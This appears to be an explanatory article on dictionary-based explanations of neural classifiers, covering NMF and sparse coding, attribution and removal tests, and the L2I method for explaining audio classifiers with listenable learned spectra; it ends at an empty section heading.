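# Dictionary-based explanations of neural classifiers: breaking a decision into learned components

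## Dictionaries, atoms and what it means to explain a decision with them

A dictionary-based explanation describes a classifier's decision using a limited set of patterns, called atoms, which together form the dictionary. It rewrites the classifier's input, or a stage of its internal computation, as a weighted sum of atoms, and then works out how much each atom contributed to the decision. If a classifier labels a street recording "dog", the atoms might be a bark, a whine and a siren. The explanation would list the amount each contributed, with the bark counting strongly for the label, the whine a little, and the siren against it.

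A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a recording or a photograph, to one of a fixed number of classes. Most of the classifiers that people want to understand are neural networks, which compute in layers, each turning one list of numbers into another. The numbers between input and output are called hidden activations. In image and audio networks, they often form a grid, called a feature map, that follows the layout of the input. The last layer gives each class a score, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns logits into probabilities. When a single logit z decides between yes and no, the probability of yes is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a logit of 0 means a probability of 50% and a logit of 3 means about 95%.

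Dictionary-based explanations can be post-hoc or by-design. A post-hoc explanation adds a dictionary to a trained classifier without changing it. The classifier keeps its accuracy, but it is uncertain whether the explanation matches what the classifier computes. A by-design explanation comes from a classifier built so that its logits depend only on the dictionary's atoms. This removes much of that uncertainty, but the restriction may reduce accuracy, and people may still be unable to interpret the atoms.

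### Why scores on single pixels often fall short

The more common kind of explanation uses no dictionary. It scores each input number separately, such as each pixel of a photograph or each cell of a spectrogram (a table of sound energy by frequency and time). For images, the scores form a heatmap. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, object that such methods typically assume the input features are already interpretable, and a single cell rarely is. Energy at 2,000 hertz a third of a second into a recording could come from a bark, a voice or a squealing brake. Similarly, a bright patch over a dog's head in a heatmap doesn't show whether the network used the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or its colour. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, describes this as the gap between "where" and "what".

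Heatmaps do not reliably help people predict a classifier's output. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) showed 1,150 online participants images together with a classifier's predictions, some with heatmaps and some without. The participants then had to guess the classifier's output on new images without heatmaps. Heatmaps helped considerably with a classifier that separated huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass. In the last session, participants who had trained with Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, guessed right 84% of the time, against 63% for those who had trained without explanations. The study also used a harder set of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and the network had misclassified half of the photographs in this set. On these, none of the six heatmap methods did better overall than no explanation.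 In another online study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that heatmaps taught participants about some image features that mattered to the network, but gave very limited help in predicting its output on new images.

So heatmaps can reveal a crude shortcut when its location makes it recognizable. Both studies give a reason to look for something better than pixel scores, but neither tested a dictionary, so they don't show that atoms are better.

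### The dictionary equation

The starting point of every method is the approximation

x ≈ Dα = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α_K d_K

Here x is one example, written as a column of m numbers. D is the dictionary, a matrix with m rows and K columns, and each column d_j is an atom. The list α = (α₁, …, α_K) is the code, and its coefficients give the amount of each atom in the example. The residual, x − Dα, is the part of the example that the weighted sum of atoms, Dα, leaves out.

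A sound can be described by its energy in four frequency bands, from low to high. A dictionary for such sounds might have two atoms, a low rumble (1, 1, 0, 0) and a high hiss (0, 0, 1, 1). The sound (2, 2, 0.5, 0.6) then has the code (2, 0.55), which replaces the four band energies with two numbers, the amounts of rumble and hiss. The sound rebuilt from this code is (2, 2, 0.55, 0.55), which leaves a residual of (0, 0, −0.05, 0.05).

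People can specify the atoms in advance, but usually an algorithm learns them from examples. With the examples as the columns of a matrix X and their codes as the columns of a matrix A, the algorithm looks for the D and A that make the squared error ‖X − DA‖² small. This matrix factorization doesn't determine a unique set of atoms. For any invertible matrix M, the dictionary DM with the codes M⁻¹A gives the same product, so infinitely many sets of atoms fit the data equally well. What the atoms look like therefore depends on the constraint added to the factorization. Hoyer points out in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* that several well-known techniques are this same factorization with different objectives or constraints.

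### Principal components, non-negative factors and sparse codes

Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the atoms to be at right angles to one another and lets both coefficients and atoms take either sign. For a given number of atoms, no other linear dictionary reconstructs the data with less squared error. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) cites this classical theorem in PCA's favour. However, the atoms can be hard to interpret. Suppose the data consist of three sounds: the rumble (1, 1, 0, 0), the hiss (0, 0, 1, 1), and both together (1, 1, 1, 1). Without the usual step of subtracting the mean, PCA yields atoms proportional to (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), or "everything" and "low minus high". It builds the rumble by adding half of each, so that the high bands cancel. The reconstruction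 is exact, but neither atom represents the rumble or the hiss alone.

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) forbids negative numbers in both D and A, so atoms cannot cancel each other. If an atom adds high-frequency energy that the example lacks, no other atom can remove it, so "everything" cannot be used to build a rumble. On the three sounds above, the only two non-negative atoms that rebuild all of them exactly are the rumble and the hiss, up to scale. Because atoms cannot cancel, they tend to shrink towards parts, meaning groups of numbers that rise and fall together. The constraint also suits many kinds of data. The energies in a spectrogram are never negative, and neither are hidden activations after the common ReLU step, which replaces negative values with zero.

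NMF tends to learn atoms that resemble parts of objects, but it does not always do so. On one set of face photographs, Hoyer reproduced the result that made NMF popular, with atoms that resemble mouths, noses and eyes. On a second set, with less well aligned faces, the atoms resembled whole faces. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, report that NMF finds no interpretable features in small patches of natural images. Alignment matters because NMF groups pixel values by position, and a nose that moves from picture to picture does not stay in one group of pixels.

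Sparse coding puts the constraint on the code: rebuild the example well while using few atoms. Counting the atoms in use leads to a search that is intractable in general, so the standard version penalizes the total size of the coefficients instead:

minimize ½‖x − Dα‖² + λ(|α₁| + … + |α_K|)

The number λ sets the penalty for using an atom. Its effect is easiest to see when the atoms have unit length and are at right angles, because each coefficient then moves towards zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero. With λ = 0.5, the coefficients 3, 0.4 and −1 become 2.5, 0 and −0.5, so the second atom drops out.

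The penalty makes it possible to use overcomplete dictionaries, which have more atoms than the data has dimensions. Without it, the code is ambiguous. Given the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the example (1, 1) is either one unit each of the first two or one unit of the third, and sparse coding selects the single atom. However, Mairal and colleagues warn that learned atoms tend to resemble one another and that codes may then not be unique, which calls for caution in representing a signal by its code. This is a serious problem for explanations because two equally good codes can point to different atoms as the cause of the same decision.

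Ordinary sparse coding still allows subtraction. *Non-negative sparse coding* combines its penalty with the sign constraint of NMF, on the argument that learning parts requires both. Hoyer's face experiments support this. With a sparseness constraint on the atoms, NMF recovered local parts from the badly aligned set as well. The user has to choose the degree of sparseness, and at a low setting the atoms were whole faces again. With either method, learning D and A together is also not guaranteed to find the best solution. Algorithms improve one while holding the other fixed, and different starting points can produce different dictionaries.

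### Atoms of the input and atoms of the hidden layers

The equation also applies when x is a network's hidden activations instead of its input. One can split the network in two, compute the hidden activations a with the first half, and factorize them as a ≈ Dα. The second half then turns the rebuilt activations Dα into logits. A person can look at or listen to an atom of the input, which is a spectrum, a waveform or an image patch. An atom of the hidden layers is a direction in activation space, so to interpret it, researchers collect the inputs with the largest coefficients for that atom and judge what they have in common.

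Schnake and colleagues prefer to build the dictionary on the input, because its atoms can have physical meanings, such as an angle or a duration, and the same dictionary can be used to compare networks with different architectures. The advantage of hidden layers is that the network has already done much of the grouping there. A late layer may respond to a dog's ear in much the same way wherever the ear appears, which no fixed pattern of pixels can do. Hidden layers may also hold more distinct features than they have dimensions, a condition known as superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys. Superposition is the main reason for using the very large dictionaries provided by sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rebuild activations from a sparse code.

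### From the code to the decision

A code describes the example. To explain the decision, a method must also link the atoms to the logit, and in one case the link is exact. Suppose the logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus a constant b, the bias, and suppose the dictionary rebuilds x without error. Then

logit = b + w·x = b + α₁(w·d₁) + … + α_K(w·d_K)

where w holds the classifier's weights and w·d_j, the sum of products of matching entries, is the class weight of atom j. Each atom contributes its coefficient times its class weight. The last layer of most networks has this form, so the formula applies to atoms of the final hidden activations.

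For the street recording, let the code be (2, 0.5, 1), the class weights for "dog" (1.5, 2, −1), and the bias 0.

| Atom | Coefficient | Class weight | Contribution | Logit without the atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Whine | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Siren | 1 | −1 | −1 | 4 |

The contributions add up to the logit, 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, and each equals the amount the logit falls when that atom is removed. A coefficient alone doesn't measure importance, since the recording contains twice as much siren as whine, yet the siren counts against the label. One reason to explain logits rather than probabilities is that changes in probability don't add up in the same way. Without the bark the probability of "dog" falls from 95% to 50%, without the whine it falls to 88%, and without the siren it rises to 98%. These changes add up to a loss of about 49 percentage points, but removing all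 three atoms at once lowers the probability by only 45.

Most classifiers are not linear in their input, and for them the agreement no longer holds. If the score is the product of two coefficients, 2 and 3, as if the classifier required a bark and an echo together, the score is 6, and removing either atom reduces it to 0. Each atom then has a removal score of 6, and the two add up to 12, twice the score being explained. The total can also be too small. If the score is the larger of two coefficients and both equal 3, removing either atom changes nothing, and the removal scores add up to 0.

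Each of these numbers correctly gives the effect of removing one atom while the others stay, but the effects are not shares of a total. They lack what Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call completeness, which means that the scores sum to the difference between the actual output and the output at some reference input. Other attribution rules, some of which Schnake and colleagues apply to atoms, restore completeness by choosing a convention for dividing joint effects, and different rules can divide the same 6 differently.

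### Reconstruction, fidelity, faithfulness and understandability

Researchers test dictionary explanations on several properties, and success on one is weak evidence for the others.

Reconstruction is how closely Dα matches x, so it concerns the data and not the decision. Fel and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a St Bernard on a lawn, where an atom for grass may be essential for reconstructing the activations but irrelevant to the label. A small residual can also contain the feature the classifier relies on. If that feature is a faint whistle that carries 1% of the energy, a dictionary can capture the other 99% and miss the whistle.

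Fidelity is how often, or how closely, the explainer's output agrees with the classifier's. Some explainers compute class scores directly from the code. For others, fidelity is measured by comparing the classifier's output on the rebuilt example with its output on the original. An explainer that picks the same class as the classifier on 90 of 100 recordings has a fidelity of 90%. High fidelity does not show that the explainer reached its answers in the same way as the classifier. Suppose a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, and in the test photographs every wolf stands in snow and no husky does. An explainer that works from the shape of the muzzle could agree with the classifier on every photograph while wrongly naming a muzzle atom, rather than a snow atom, as the reason for the decision.

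An explanation is faithful if the classifier actually relies on the atoms with high relevance, where relevance is the score for an atom's contribution to one decision. In the wolf example, we can test this by changing the snow and leaving the muzzle alone. Shi and colleagues make similar distinctions for features in hidden layers, using a six-level scale for the strength of a claim. Getting the same behaviour after replacing activations with their reconstruction supports one claim. A stronger claim is that changing a single feature changes the behaviour through the supposed route. Usage is loose, and some authors call faithfulness in this sense "fidelity".

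Understandability is whether a person can grasp the explanation and use it. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's parameters is perfectly faithful but impossible for a human to follow, while a simple rule that is easy to follow may misdescribe the network. They also compared heatmap methods on faithfulness and understandability, and none of the faithfulness measures they examined predicted when a method would help their participants. A method that does well on automatic tests may therefore still need testing with people.

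### The removal test

The usual test of faithfulness is to remove what the explanation marks as important and run the classifier again. When the atoms represent parts of the input, the score for atom j is f(x) − f(x − α_j d_j), where f is the classifier's logit and α_j is the coefficient of atom d_j. When the atoms represent parts of the hidden-layer activations, researchers set α_j to zero, rebuild the activations and pass them through the rest of the network.

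A fuller version removes atoms one at a time, starting with the most relevant, and records the logit after each removal. On the street recording, removing bark, whine and siren in that order takes the logit from 3 to 0, −1 and 0. The reverse order takes it from 3 to 4, 3 and 0. A faster fall indicates a better ranking, and a random order serves as a baseline. The insertion test instead starts from an empty example and adds the most relevant atoms first.

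All these tests share a weakness, which is that an input with parts removed may be unlike anything the classifier was trained on. Real recordings have some noise in every frequency band, so silencing one band makes a recording unusual, and the logit may fall because of that. Sarpong and Commey, summarizing work by Hooker and colleagues, note that this effect can entirely account for an explanation's apparent faithfulness.

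The choice of what replaces the removed part also matters. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 heatmap methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and varied only the replacement for deleted pixels, such as zeros, averages or noise. The ranking of the methods changed markedly with the replacement. They proved that the problem arises even for linear classifiers. Setting a pixel to zero changes a linear score by the pixel's weight times its value, while adding noise changes it by the weight times the noise, regardless of the pixel's value. Suppose one pixel has weight 3 and value 0.1, and another has weight 1 and value 0.9. Zeroing them changes the score by 0.3 and 0.9 respectively, while adding noise that averages 0.5 changes it by 1.5 and 0.5, so the two tests rank the pixels in opposite orders. Among the existing replacements they tested, those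 that removed more information also pushed the images further from the training data.

Atoms reduce this difficulty but don't remove it. Many recordings contain no bark, so setting a bark atom's coefficient to zero is a more natural way to remove the bark than covering a dog's head with a grey square is to remove the head. But subtracting an imperfect atom leaves traces, and removing an atom from hidden activations can produce a combination that no real input would produce. The rebuilt example may be unrealistic even before anything is removed. Fel and colleagues point out that PCA can return negative activations at a point in the network where only zero or positive values occur.

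Several remedies exist, all with drawbacks. ROAR, from Hooker and colleagues, removes the supposedly important parts from the training data too, trains a new classifier on what remains, and compares its accuracy with that after random removal. This takes a lot of computation and tests a different classifier from the one that needed explaining. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews the later attempts. ROAD fills the holes with estimated content instead of retraining, after its developers found that the outline of the holes could reveal the class. The video method regenerates the input without the removed content and checks the result against random removals of the same number of parts. This last check takes little enough computation to use with any dictionary method. Removing the three most relevant atoms should lower the logit clearly more than removing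 three at random.

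## Listen to Interpret: explaining an audio classifier with learned sound patterns

Sound suits the dictionary equation well because spectrograms have no negative entries, overlapping sounds roughly add up, and a person can listen to an atom instead of guessing what it stands for. *Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) builds on these properties with a post-hoc explainer called L2I, which attaches a second, smaller network to a trained audio classifier. This network describes a recording as a mixture of learned spectra, estimates how much each spectrum contributed to the predicted class, and turns the most relevant ones back into sound.

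### An explanation to listen to

Parekh and colleagues imagine a classifier in a house that reports an alarm while a dog barks and a baby cries. A good explanation would let the resident hear the alarm with everything else turned down. Marking the alarm on a spectrogram would help less, because few people can read one. Using a heatmap to make the important parts of the recording louder than the rest doesn't work well either. Heatmaps are smooth, and many audio classifiers take a mel spectrogram as input, which merges neighbouring frequencies into a small number of bands (128 in this case). When the researchers filtered a noisy recording this way, much of the noise remained.

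The explanation should contain only the parts of the sound that the classifier used, whereas source separation tries to recover the complete alarm. If the classifier recognises alarms by one high overtone, the correct output is that overtone alone, even if it sounds thin and strange. So a clean, complete alarm is not in itself a sign of a good explanation.

### The earlier listenable methods, SLIME and audioLIME

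Two earlier methods also produce explanations people can hear. Both adapt LIME, a general technique that explains a single decision by randomly switching off parts of the input, running the classifier on each altered version, and fitting a linear model to the results. Each part's weight in the linear model is its score. The methods differ in what they treat as a part.

*Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis* (Mishra, Sturm and Dixon, 2017) presents SLIME, which cuts a recording into stretches of time, bands of frequency, or blocks of both. In one demonstration, the researchers divided each one-second music excerpt into ten pieces and used 1,000 altered versions to explain each decision of a singing detector. One detector, a simple decision tree, gave an excerpt an 80% probability of containing singing. The singer was audible only in the first four pieces,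 but two of the three most influential pieces contained only instruments. This was a reason to distrust the detector, even though its answer was right.

SLIME needs no training and no access to the classifier's internals, but the pieces it scores are crude. Mishra and colleagues note that a piece must last at least 100 milliseconds to be clearly audible. If a voice and a guitar sound together throughout the excerpt, each piece of time contains both, and its score doesn't show which one mattered. Cutting by frequency as well helps only where the two occupy different bands. In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) showed that SLIME's explanations also change with the number of altered versions and with what fills the gaps left by removed pieces, the same difficulty that Picard and colleagues found with deleted pixels.

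In *audioLIME*, Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020) replaced these pieces with instruments and voices extracted by a source-separation system. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) explains why. In a photograph, a near object hides what is behind it, so each pixel can be assigned to one object. Sounds don't hide each other this way, so a single spectrogram cell can contain energy from several sounds. Separated sources can overlap, and each makes sense when played alone.

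audioLIME requires an existing system that can separate the relevant sources. One of the separation models used with it splits music into bass, drums, guitar, piano, strings and a remainder. Those categories are reasonable for pop music but useless for a street with saws, engines and dogs. L2I doesn't need a predefined list because it learns its parts from the training recordings. It also trains one interpreter for all recordings, whereas SLIME and audioLIME fit a new linear model to each. However, L2I requires access to the classifier's hidden layers.

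### A spectrogram as the product of two tables

L2I starts with the short-time Fourier transform, which cuts a recording into short overlapping windows, or frames, and measures the magnitude of each frequency in each frame. Parekh and colleagues use windows of about 23 milliseconds, starting every 11.5 milliseconds. This gives 513 frequency bins and, for a five-second clip, 431 frames. They replace each magnitude v with log(1 + v), because this scale is closer to the way people perceive loudness. This produces a log-magnitude spectrogram X with F rows, one for each frequency bin, and T columns, one for each frame.

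Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates X by a product:

X ≈ WH

W is the dictionary, which the previous section called D. It has F rows and K columns, and each column w_k is an atom, here a spectrum. H has K rows and T columns, and its row h_k gives the strength of atom k in each frame. Each column of H is the code of one frame. For a five-second clip and 100 atoms, H has about 43,000 entries, compared with about 221,000 in X. Only H represents time, so if a bark comes two seconds later, its atoms stay the same and its coefficients shift along the rows of H.

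The logarithm makes addition less accurate. If two sounds each have magnitude 10 in the same cell and their magnitudes add, the mixture has the value log(1 + 20), or about 3.0, but the separate values of log(1 + 10) add up to about 4.8. A sum of atoms can therefore only approximate the mixture where sounds overlap strongly.

### Learning the dictionary first

The researchers learn W before they train anything else, and then keep it fixed. They use sparse NMF, which solves

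minimize ‖X_train − WH‖² + μ × (sum of all entries of H)

where W and H have no negative entries and every atom has length 1. X_train contains the spectrograms of many training recordings side by side, and μ sets the penalty on the coefficients.

Le Roux, Weninger and Hershey (2015), in *Sparse NMF*, explain why both the penalty and the fixed length matter. Without the penalty, a large dictionary can become trivial. With 513 atoms, for example, each atom could be a single frequency bin, and the dictionary would rebuild every sound without identifying any. The penalty discourages this because the coefficients add up to much more when a bark is rebuilt from hundreds of single frequencies than from one bark-shaped atom. But if the atoms' length weren't fixed, the algorithm could shrink the penalty just by rescaling, since multiplying all atoms by 10 and dividing all coefficients by 10 leaves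 WH unchanged and cuts the penalty by 90%.

The algorithm starts from random positive numbers and alternates between improving H and improving W. The step for H, with squared error, is

H ← H × (WᵀX) / (WᵀWH + μ)

with multiplication and division entry by entry, and Wᵀ standing for W with rows and columns exchanged. Every factor is non-negative, so no entry can become negative. A coefficient grows when the current product falls short of the data in the frequencies of its atom, and μ in the denominator pulls all coefficients down. The step for W is longer because it has to take the length of the atoms into account. Le Roux and colleagues warn against a common shortcut, which ignores the length during the step and rescales both tables afterwards. The rescaling can increase the penalty, so the total cost may rise from one step to the next.

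Parekh and colleagues adapted the training data to each collection of recordings. ESC-50 has 2,000 five-second clips of 50 kinds of environmental sound, most of them fairly clean. For this collection, they combined the 1,600 training clips and learned 100 atoms in a single factorization.

That method failed on SONYC-UST, a collection of recordings from noise sensors around New York City, with eight labels such as "dog", "engine" and "powered saw". Nearly all of these recordings contain traffic and other background noise, and as a result many of the learned atoms represented noise. The researchers instead began by learning 10 noise atoms from recordings that carried none of the eight labels. Then, for each label, they learned 10 new atoms from 700 recordings that carried it, while holding the noise atoms fixed. Since the noise atoms already account for most of the background, duplicating it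 in the new atoms would barely improve the fit, so the new atoms can represent what remains. The final dictionary leaves out the noise atoms and keeps the 8 × 10 = 80 atoms learned for the labels, though some of these still resemble noise.

The extended version, *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2023), added OpenMIC-2018, a collection of music clips labelled with 20 instruments. Background noise is rare in these clips, so 15 atoms per instrument, 300 in all, were enough without a noise step. No formula gives the right number of atoms, so the researchers considered the variety of the sounds, the 128 atoms used in earlier work, and the point at which a larger dictionary stopped reducing the error.

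The street and music dictionaries are learned from one class at a time, but the explainer has no information about which class each atom came from. An atom learned from engine recordings may therefore count towards "powered saw".

### The interpreter network

L2I computes H for a new recording from the classifier's own hidden activations, and this is the central idea of the design. Ordinary NMF could also compute H, by holding W fixed and repeating the step for H above. That code would describe the recording accurately, but it would not depend on the classifier, so two classifiers that made opposite decisions about a clip would get the same code.

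The classifier in the experiments is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over its input. It has six blocks of layers and was trained on AudioSet, a very large collection of labelled sounds, before the researchers adapted it to each task. L2I uses the feature maps from the last three blocks, which are closer to the decision and tend to respond to more complex patterns than earlier blocks do. When the researchers gave the interpreter the raw input instead, it agreed with the classifier about half as often.

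A network named Ψ (psi) converts these feature maps into H. A feature map in an audio network has a time axis and a frequency axis, and there is one map for each of several hundred learned filters, or channels. H has only atoms and frames. So Ψ has to do three things:

- shrink the frequency axis until it disappears,
- stretch the time axis to T frames,
- reduce the number of channels to K, one for each atom.

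Ψ ends with a ReLU step, so H has no negative entries. In Subakan and Paissan's (2022) *Source code for speechbrain.lobes.models.L2I*, a public re-implementation for the speech toolkit SpeechBrain, the three sets of feature maps have 2,048, 1,024 and 512 channels. Ψ reduces each of the two larger sets to 512 channels, stacks all three, and outputs a table of 100 atoms by 431 frames.

A second and much simpler component, Θ (theta), imitates the classifier. It first summarises each row of H in one number, by taking a weighted sum over time:

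z = Ha

The vector a holds one attention weight per frame, and z_k is the pooled activation of atom k. A linear layer multiplies each z_k by a class weight θ_c,k and adds the products to get a logit for class c. If each recording has exactly one label, softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add to 1. If a recording can have several labels, each logit is converted to a probability separately.

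Parekh and colleagues deliberately kept Θ this simple. Everything after H is a weighted sum, so each atom's contribution to the interpreter's logit is exact and easy to read off. The complicated, opaque computation is all in Ψ. They also tried max pooling, which uses only the frame where an atom is strongest.

In the SpeechBrain version, Subakan and Paissan learn one pooling weight for each frame position and use it for every recording. The same bark can therefore count for more at one moment in a clip than at another, and a clip of a different length needs a newly trained layer. The pooling weights can also be negative, so an atom with a positive class weight can count against its class if it sounds at a position with a negative pooling weight.

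### What the three losses prevent

Training adjusts Ψ and Θ and leaves the classifier and the dictionary alone. It minimizes the sum, over all training recordings, of

L_FID + λ_R ‖X − WH‖² + λ_S × (sum of all entries of H)

where λ_R and λ_S set the weights of the second and third terms.

The fidelity loss L_FID compares the two sets of probabilities. Write f_c for the classifier's probability of class c and g_c for the interpreter's. Then

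L_FID = −(f₁ log g₁ + f₂ log g₂ + …)

which is smallest when g equals f. For recordings with several labels, the loss also includes matching terms for the probability that each label is absent. The target is the classifier's output, whether or not it is correct. If the classifier mistakes a crying baby for a car horn, as it did with one of the test recordings, the interpreter should make the same mistake. Without the fidelity loss, H would be just another description of the sound, and the class weights would have nothing to do with the classifier.

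The reconstruction loss ‖X − WH‖² connects the rows of H to the atoms. Without it, the interpreter could match the classifier's output perfectly even if the numbers in H had nothing to do with the atoms. Row 7 might encode "probably a dog" while atom 7 was the spectrum of a siren, and playing atom 7 as the explanation would mislead the listener. The loss pushes row 7 to follow the actual strength of atom 7 in the sound, though the match may not be exact.

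The sparsity loss keeps the coefficients small and many of them at zero. Without it, H could spread a sound over dozens of similar atoms, each contributing little, and no small set of them would explain the decision. This loss matters more as the dictionary grows.

These aims conflict, because the H that best rebuilds the sound is not the H that best predicts the classifier's output. For ESC-50 and the street recordings, the researchers set λ_R to 10 and λ_S to 0.8. Raising λ_R to 100 on the street recordings barely improved the reconstruction and made the interpreter much worse at matching the classifier's output. A very high λ_S made the reconstruction worse. On one older graphics card, training took about 50 minutes for each of the five train-test splits of ESC-50 and about 150 minutes for the street recordings. Learning the dictionary took 30 to 40% of that time.

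### Selecting the relevant atoms

To explain why the classifier assigned class c to a recording, L2I computes the relevance of each atom k:

r_k = z_k θ_c,k / max_l |z_l θ_c,l|

The numerator is the atom's coefficient times its class weight, which is its contribution to the interpreter's logit, as in the linear case of the previous section. The denominator is the largest absolute value of any atom's contribution, so relevance lies between −1 and 1. L2I then selects all atoms with relevance above a threshold τ, which the user sets between 0 and 1.

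The street recording example now has a fourth atom, for traffic hum, and three frames of sound with attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

| Atom | Strength in the three frames | Pooled activation | Class weight for "dog" | Contribution | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | 0, 3, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Whine | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Siren | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.33 |
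| Traffic hum | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.20 |

The bark's pooled activation is 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2, and the interpreter's logit for "dog" is 3 + 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 3.6. With τ = 0.5, L2I selects only the bark. Lowering τ to 0.3 adds the whine, and lowering it to 0.1 also adds the hum. The hum is the strongest sound in the recording, but it has little relevance because its class weight is small.

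No positive threshold selects the siren, because the method plays only evidence for the class. A listener won't learn from the sound that the siren cancelled the whine's contribution, although the relevance scores do show it. Dividing by the largest absolute contribution can also keep positive evidence out of the explanation. If the contributions were −4 and 1, the relevances would be −1 and 0.25, and with τ = 0.3 the explanation would be silent. Relevance also can't be compared between recordings, because the top atom scores 1 or −1 whether its contribution is large or tiny.

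The relevance scores are exact for the interpreter, but they are meant to explain the classifier. On ESC-50, the most likely class differed between the two for about a third of the test clips, so for those clips the scores explain the interpreter's output rather than the classifier's.

### Turning the selected atoms back into sound

It would be possible to play w_k h_k, the atom's spectrum at its estimated strength over time, but this is only a rough copy of the original sound. L2I uses the atoms as a filter on the recording instead. This procedure, soft masking, gives atom k the following part of the spectrogram:

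X_k = X × (w_k h_k) / (WH)

where multiplication and division again work cell by cell. Each cell of X goes to the atoms in proportion to their share of the reconstruction, and the parts X₁, …, X_K add up exactly to X. Adding the parts of the selected atoms gives the spectrogram of the explanation.

Suppose the reconstruction of one cell in the second frame of the street recording is made up of 1.5 from the bark, 0.1 from the whine, 0.1 from the siren and 0.3 from the hum. If L2I has selected the bark and the whine, their share is 1.6 out of 2, or 80%. If the actual value in X is 2.4, the explanation receives 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92. Undoing the logarithm turns 2.4 into a magnitude of about 10.0 and 1.92 into about 5.8, so the cell keeps 58% of its magnitude. With a 20% share, it would keep only 6%. Masking on the logarithmic scale therefore suppresses the unselected sounds much more strongly than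 applying the same shares to the magnitudes would, which may contribute to how clean the results sound.

Because the parts add up to X, the mask must also assign background noise to some atom. The street dictionary has no dedicated noise atoms, so the mask assigns traffic noise to whichever class atoms overlap it, and some of that noise can appear in the explanation.

The last step converts the magnitudes to a waveform, which also requires the phase, the position of each wave within its cycle. A magnitude spectrogram lacks phase, so L2I takes it from the original recording and then applies the inverse Fourier transform. The result is exact if nothing has been filtered out. Where two sounds overlap, the phase is that of the mixture, so the result is approximate. Parekh and colleagues suggest that an algorithm for estimating phase might do better. The user can listen to all the selected atoms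 together or to each one separately.

L2I uses two spectrograms of each recording. The classifier receives a mel spectrogram, which has lost the detail needed for playback, so the atoms and the mask apply to a separate, full spectrogram.

### Making the interpreter the classifier

In the extended version, Parekh and colleagues also used the architecture for by-design explanation. In this setting, the interpreter produces the final prediction, g(x) = Θ(Ψ(hidden activations of x)), so every decision passes through the atoms.

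The hidden layers need different treatment in this case. In the post-hoc version they come from a classifier that already works, while here they have not yet learned the task. The researchers therefore train the hidden layers, Ψ and Θ together and add a classification loss:

L_f + λ_F L_FID + λ_R ‖X − WH‖² + λ_S × (sum of all entries of H)

where L_f = −log f_y, and f_y is the probability that the original output layer gives to the correct class y. (This is the version for recordings with one label.) The dictionary stays fixed as before.

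The classification loss applies to the original output f, even though the predictions come from g, so the interpreter learns the correct labels only indirectly, by imitating f through the fidelity loss. A variant with the classification loss on g was less accurate on all three collections. The researchers think this is because training f directly gives the hidden layers better representations for Ψ to work with. The by-design version was still less accurate than the unrestricted classifier, by about 12 percentage points on ESC-50.

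Parekh and colleagues regard faithfulness as guaranteed in this version because the interpreter produces the output. That is right for the steps from H to the logit, where the contributions are exact, but less clear for the steps before H. Ψ is still a deep network that receives information about the whole recording, and the reconstruction loss only encourages the rows of H to match the audible strength of the atoms. If Ψ raised the bark coefficient slightly whenever it detected the jingle of a dog's collar, the explanation would attribute the jingle's effect to the bark. Checking for this would take a removal test, as with a post-hoc explanation.

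### Limits of the design

Parekh and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their work. Choosing the loss weights and other settings takes experience with both neural networks and audio. The 2022 experiments covered two collections and one network architecture, and the extension added a third collection but kept the same architecture. The interpreter's design depends on the task and the classifier. Ψ is designed for a convolutional network with a spectrogram-like input, whose feature maps keep time and frequency on separate axes. A classifier without such maps would need a new Ψ.

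In the SpeechBrain code, Ψ depends closely on the classifier it explains. Subakan and Paissan's version stops with an error unless the three feature maps have the expected proportions, and it adds padding to fit one specific classifier. The same file contains a second, different Ψ that takes a single hidden layer and enlarges it in five steps. The losses and the relevance formula carry over to other classifiers unchanged, but the network that produces H may have to change.

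*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024), a later method, also produces explanations that people can listen to, but it doesn't use atoms. It trains a network to produce the mask directly from the classifier's hidden activations. The training favours masks for which the classifier keeps its decision on the selected part of the recording and loses confidence on the rest. This ties the explanation to how the classifier behaves on altered sound, which none of L2I's losses do. But the listener gets a single filtered recording, so they cannot hear the bark and the whine separately or compare their contributions.

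## How well the audio explanations hold up when tested

L2I's relevance scores explain the classifier better when the interpreter agrees with it more often and when the classifier relies on the atoms that L2I selects. Parekh and colleagues tested both conditions and also played explanations to listeners. L-MAC, the mask method from *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, has since outscored L2I on most automatic tests, but some of those tests favour L-MAC, and some measure less than their names suggest.

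### Agreement with the classifier

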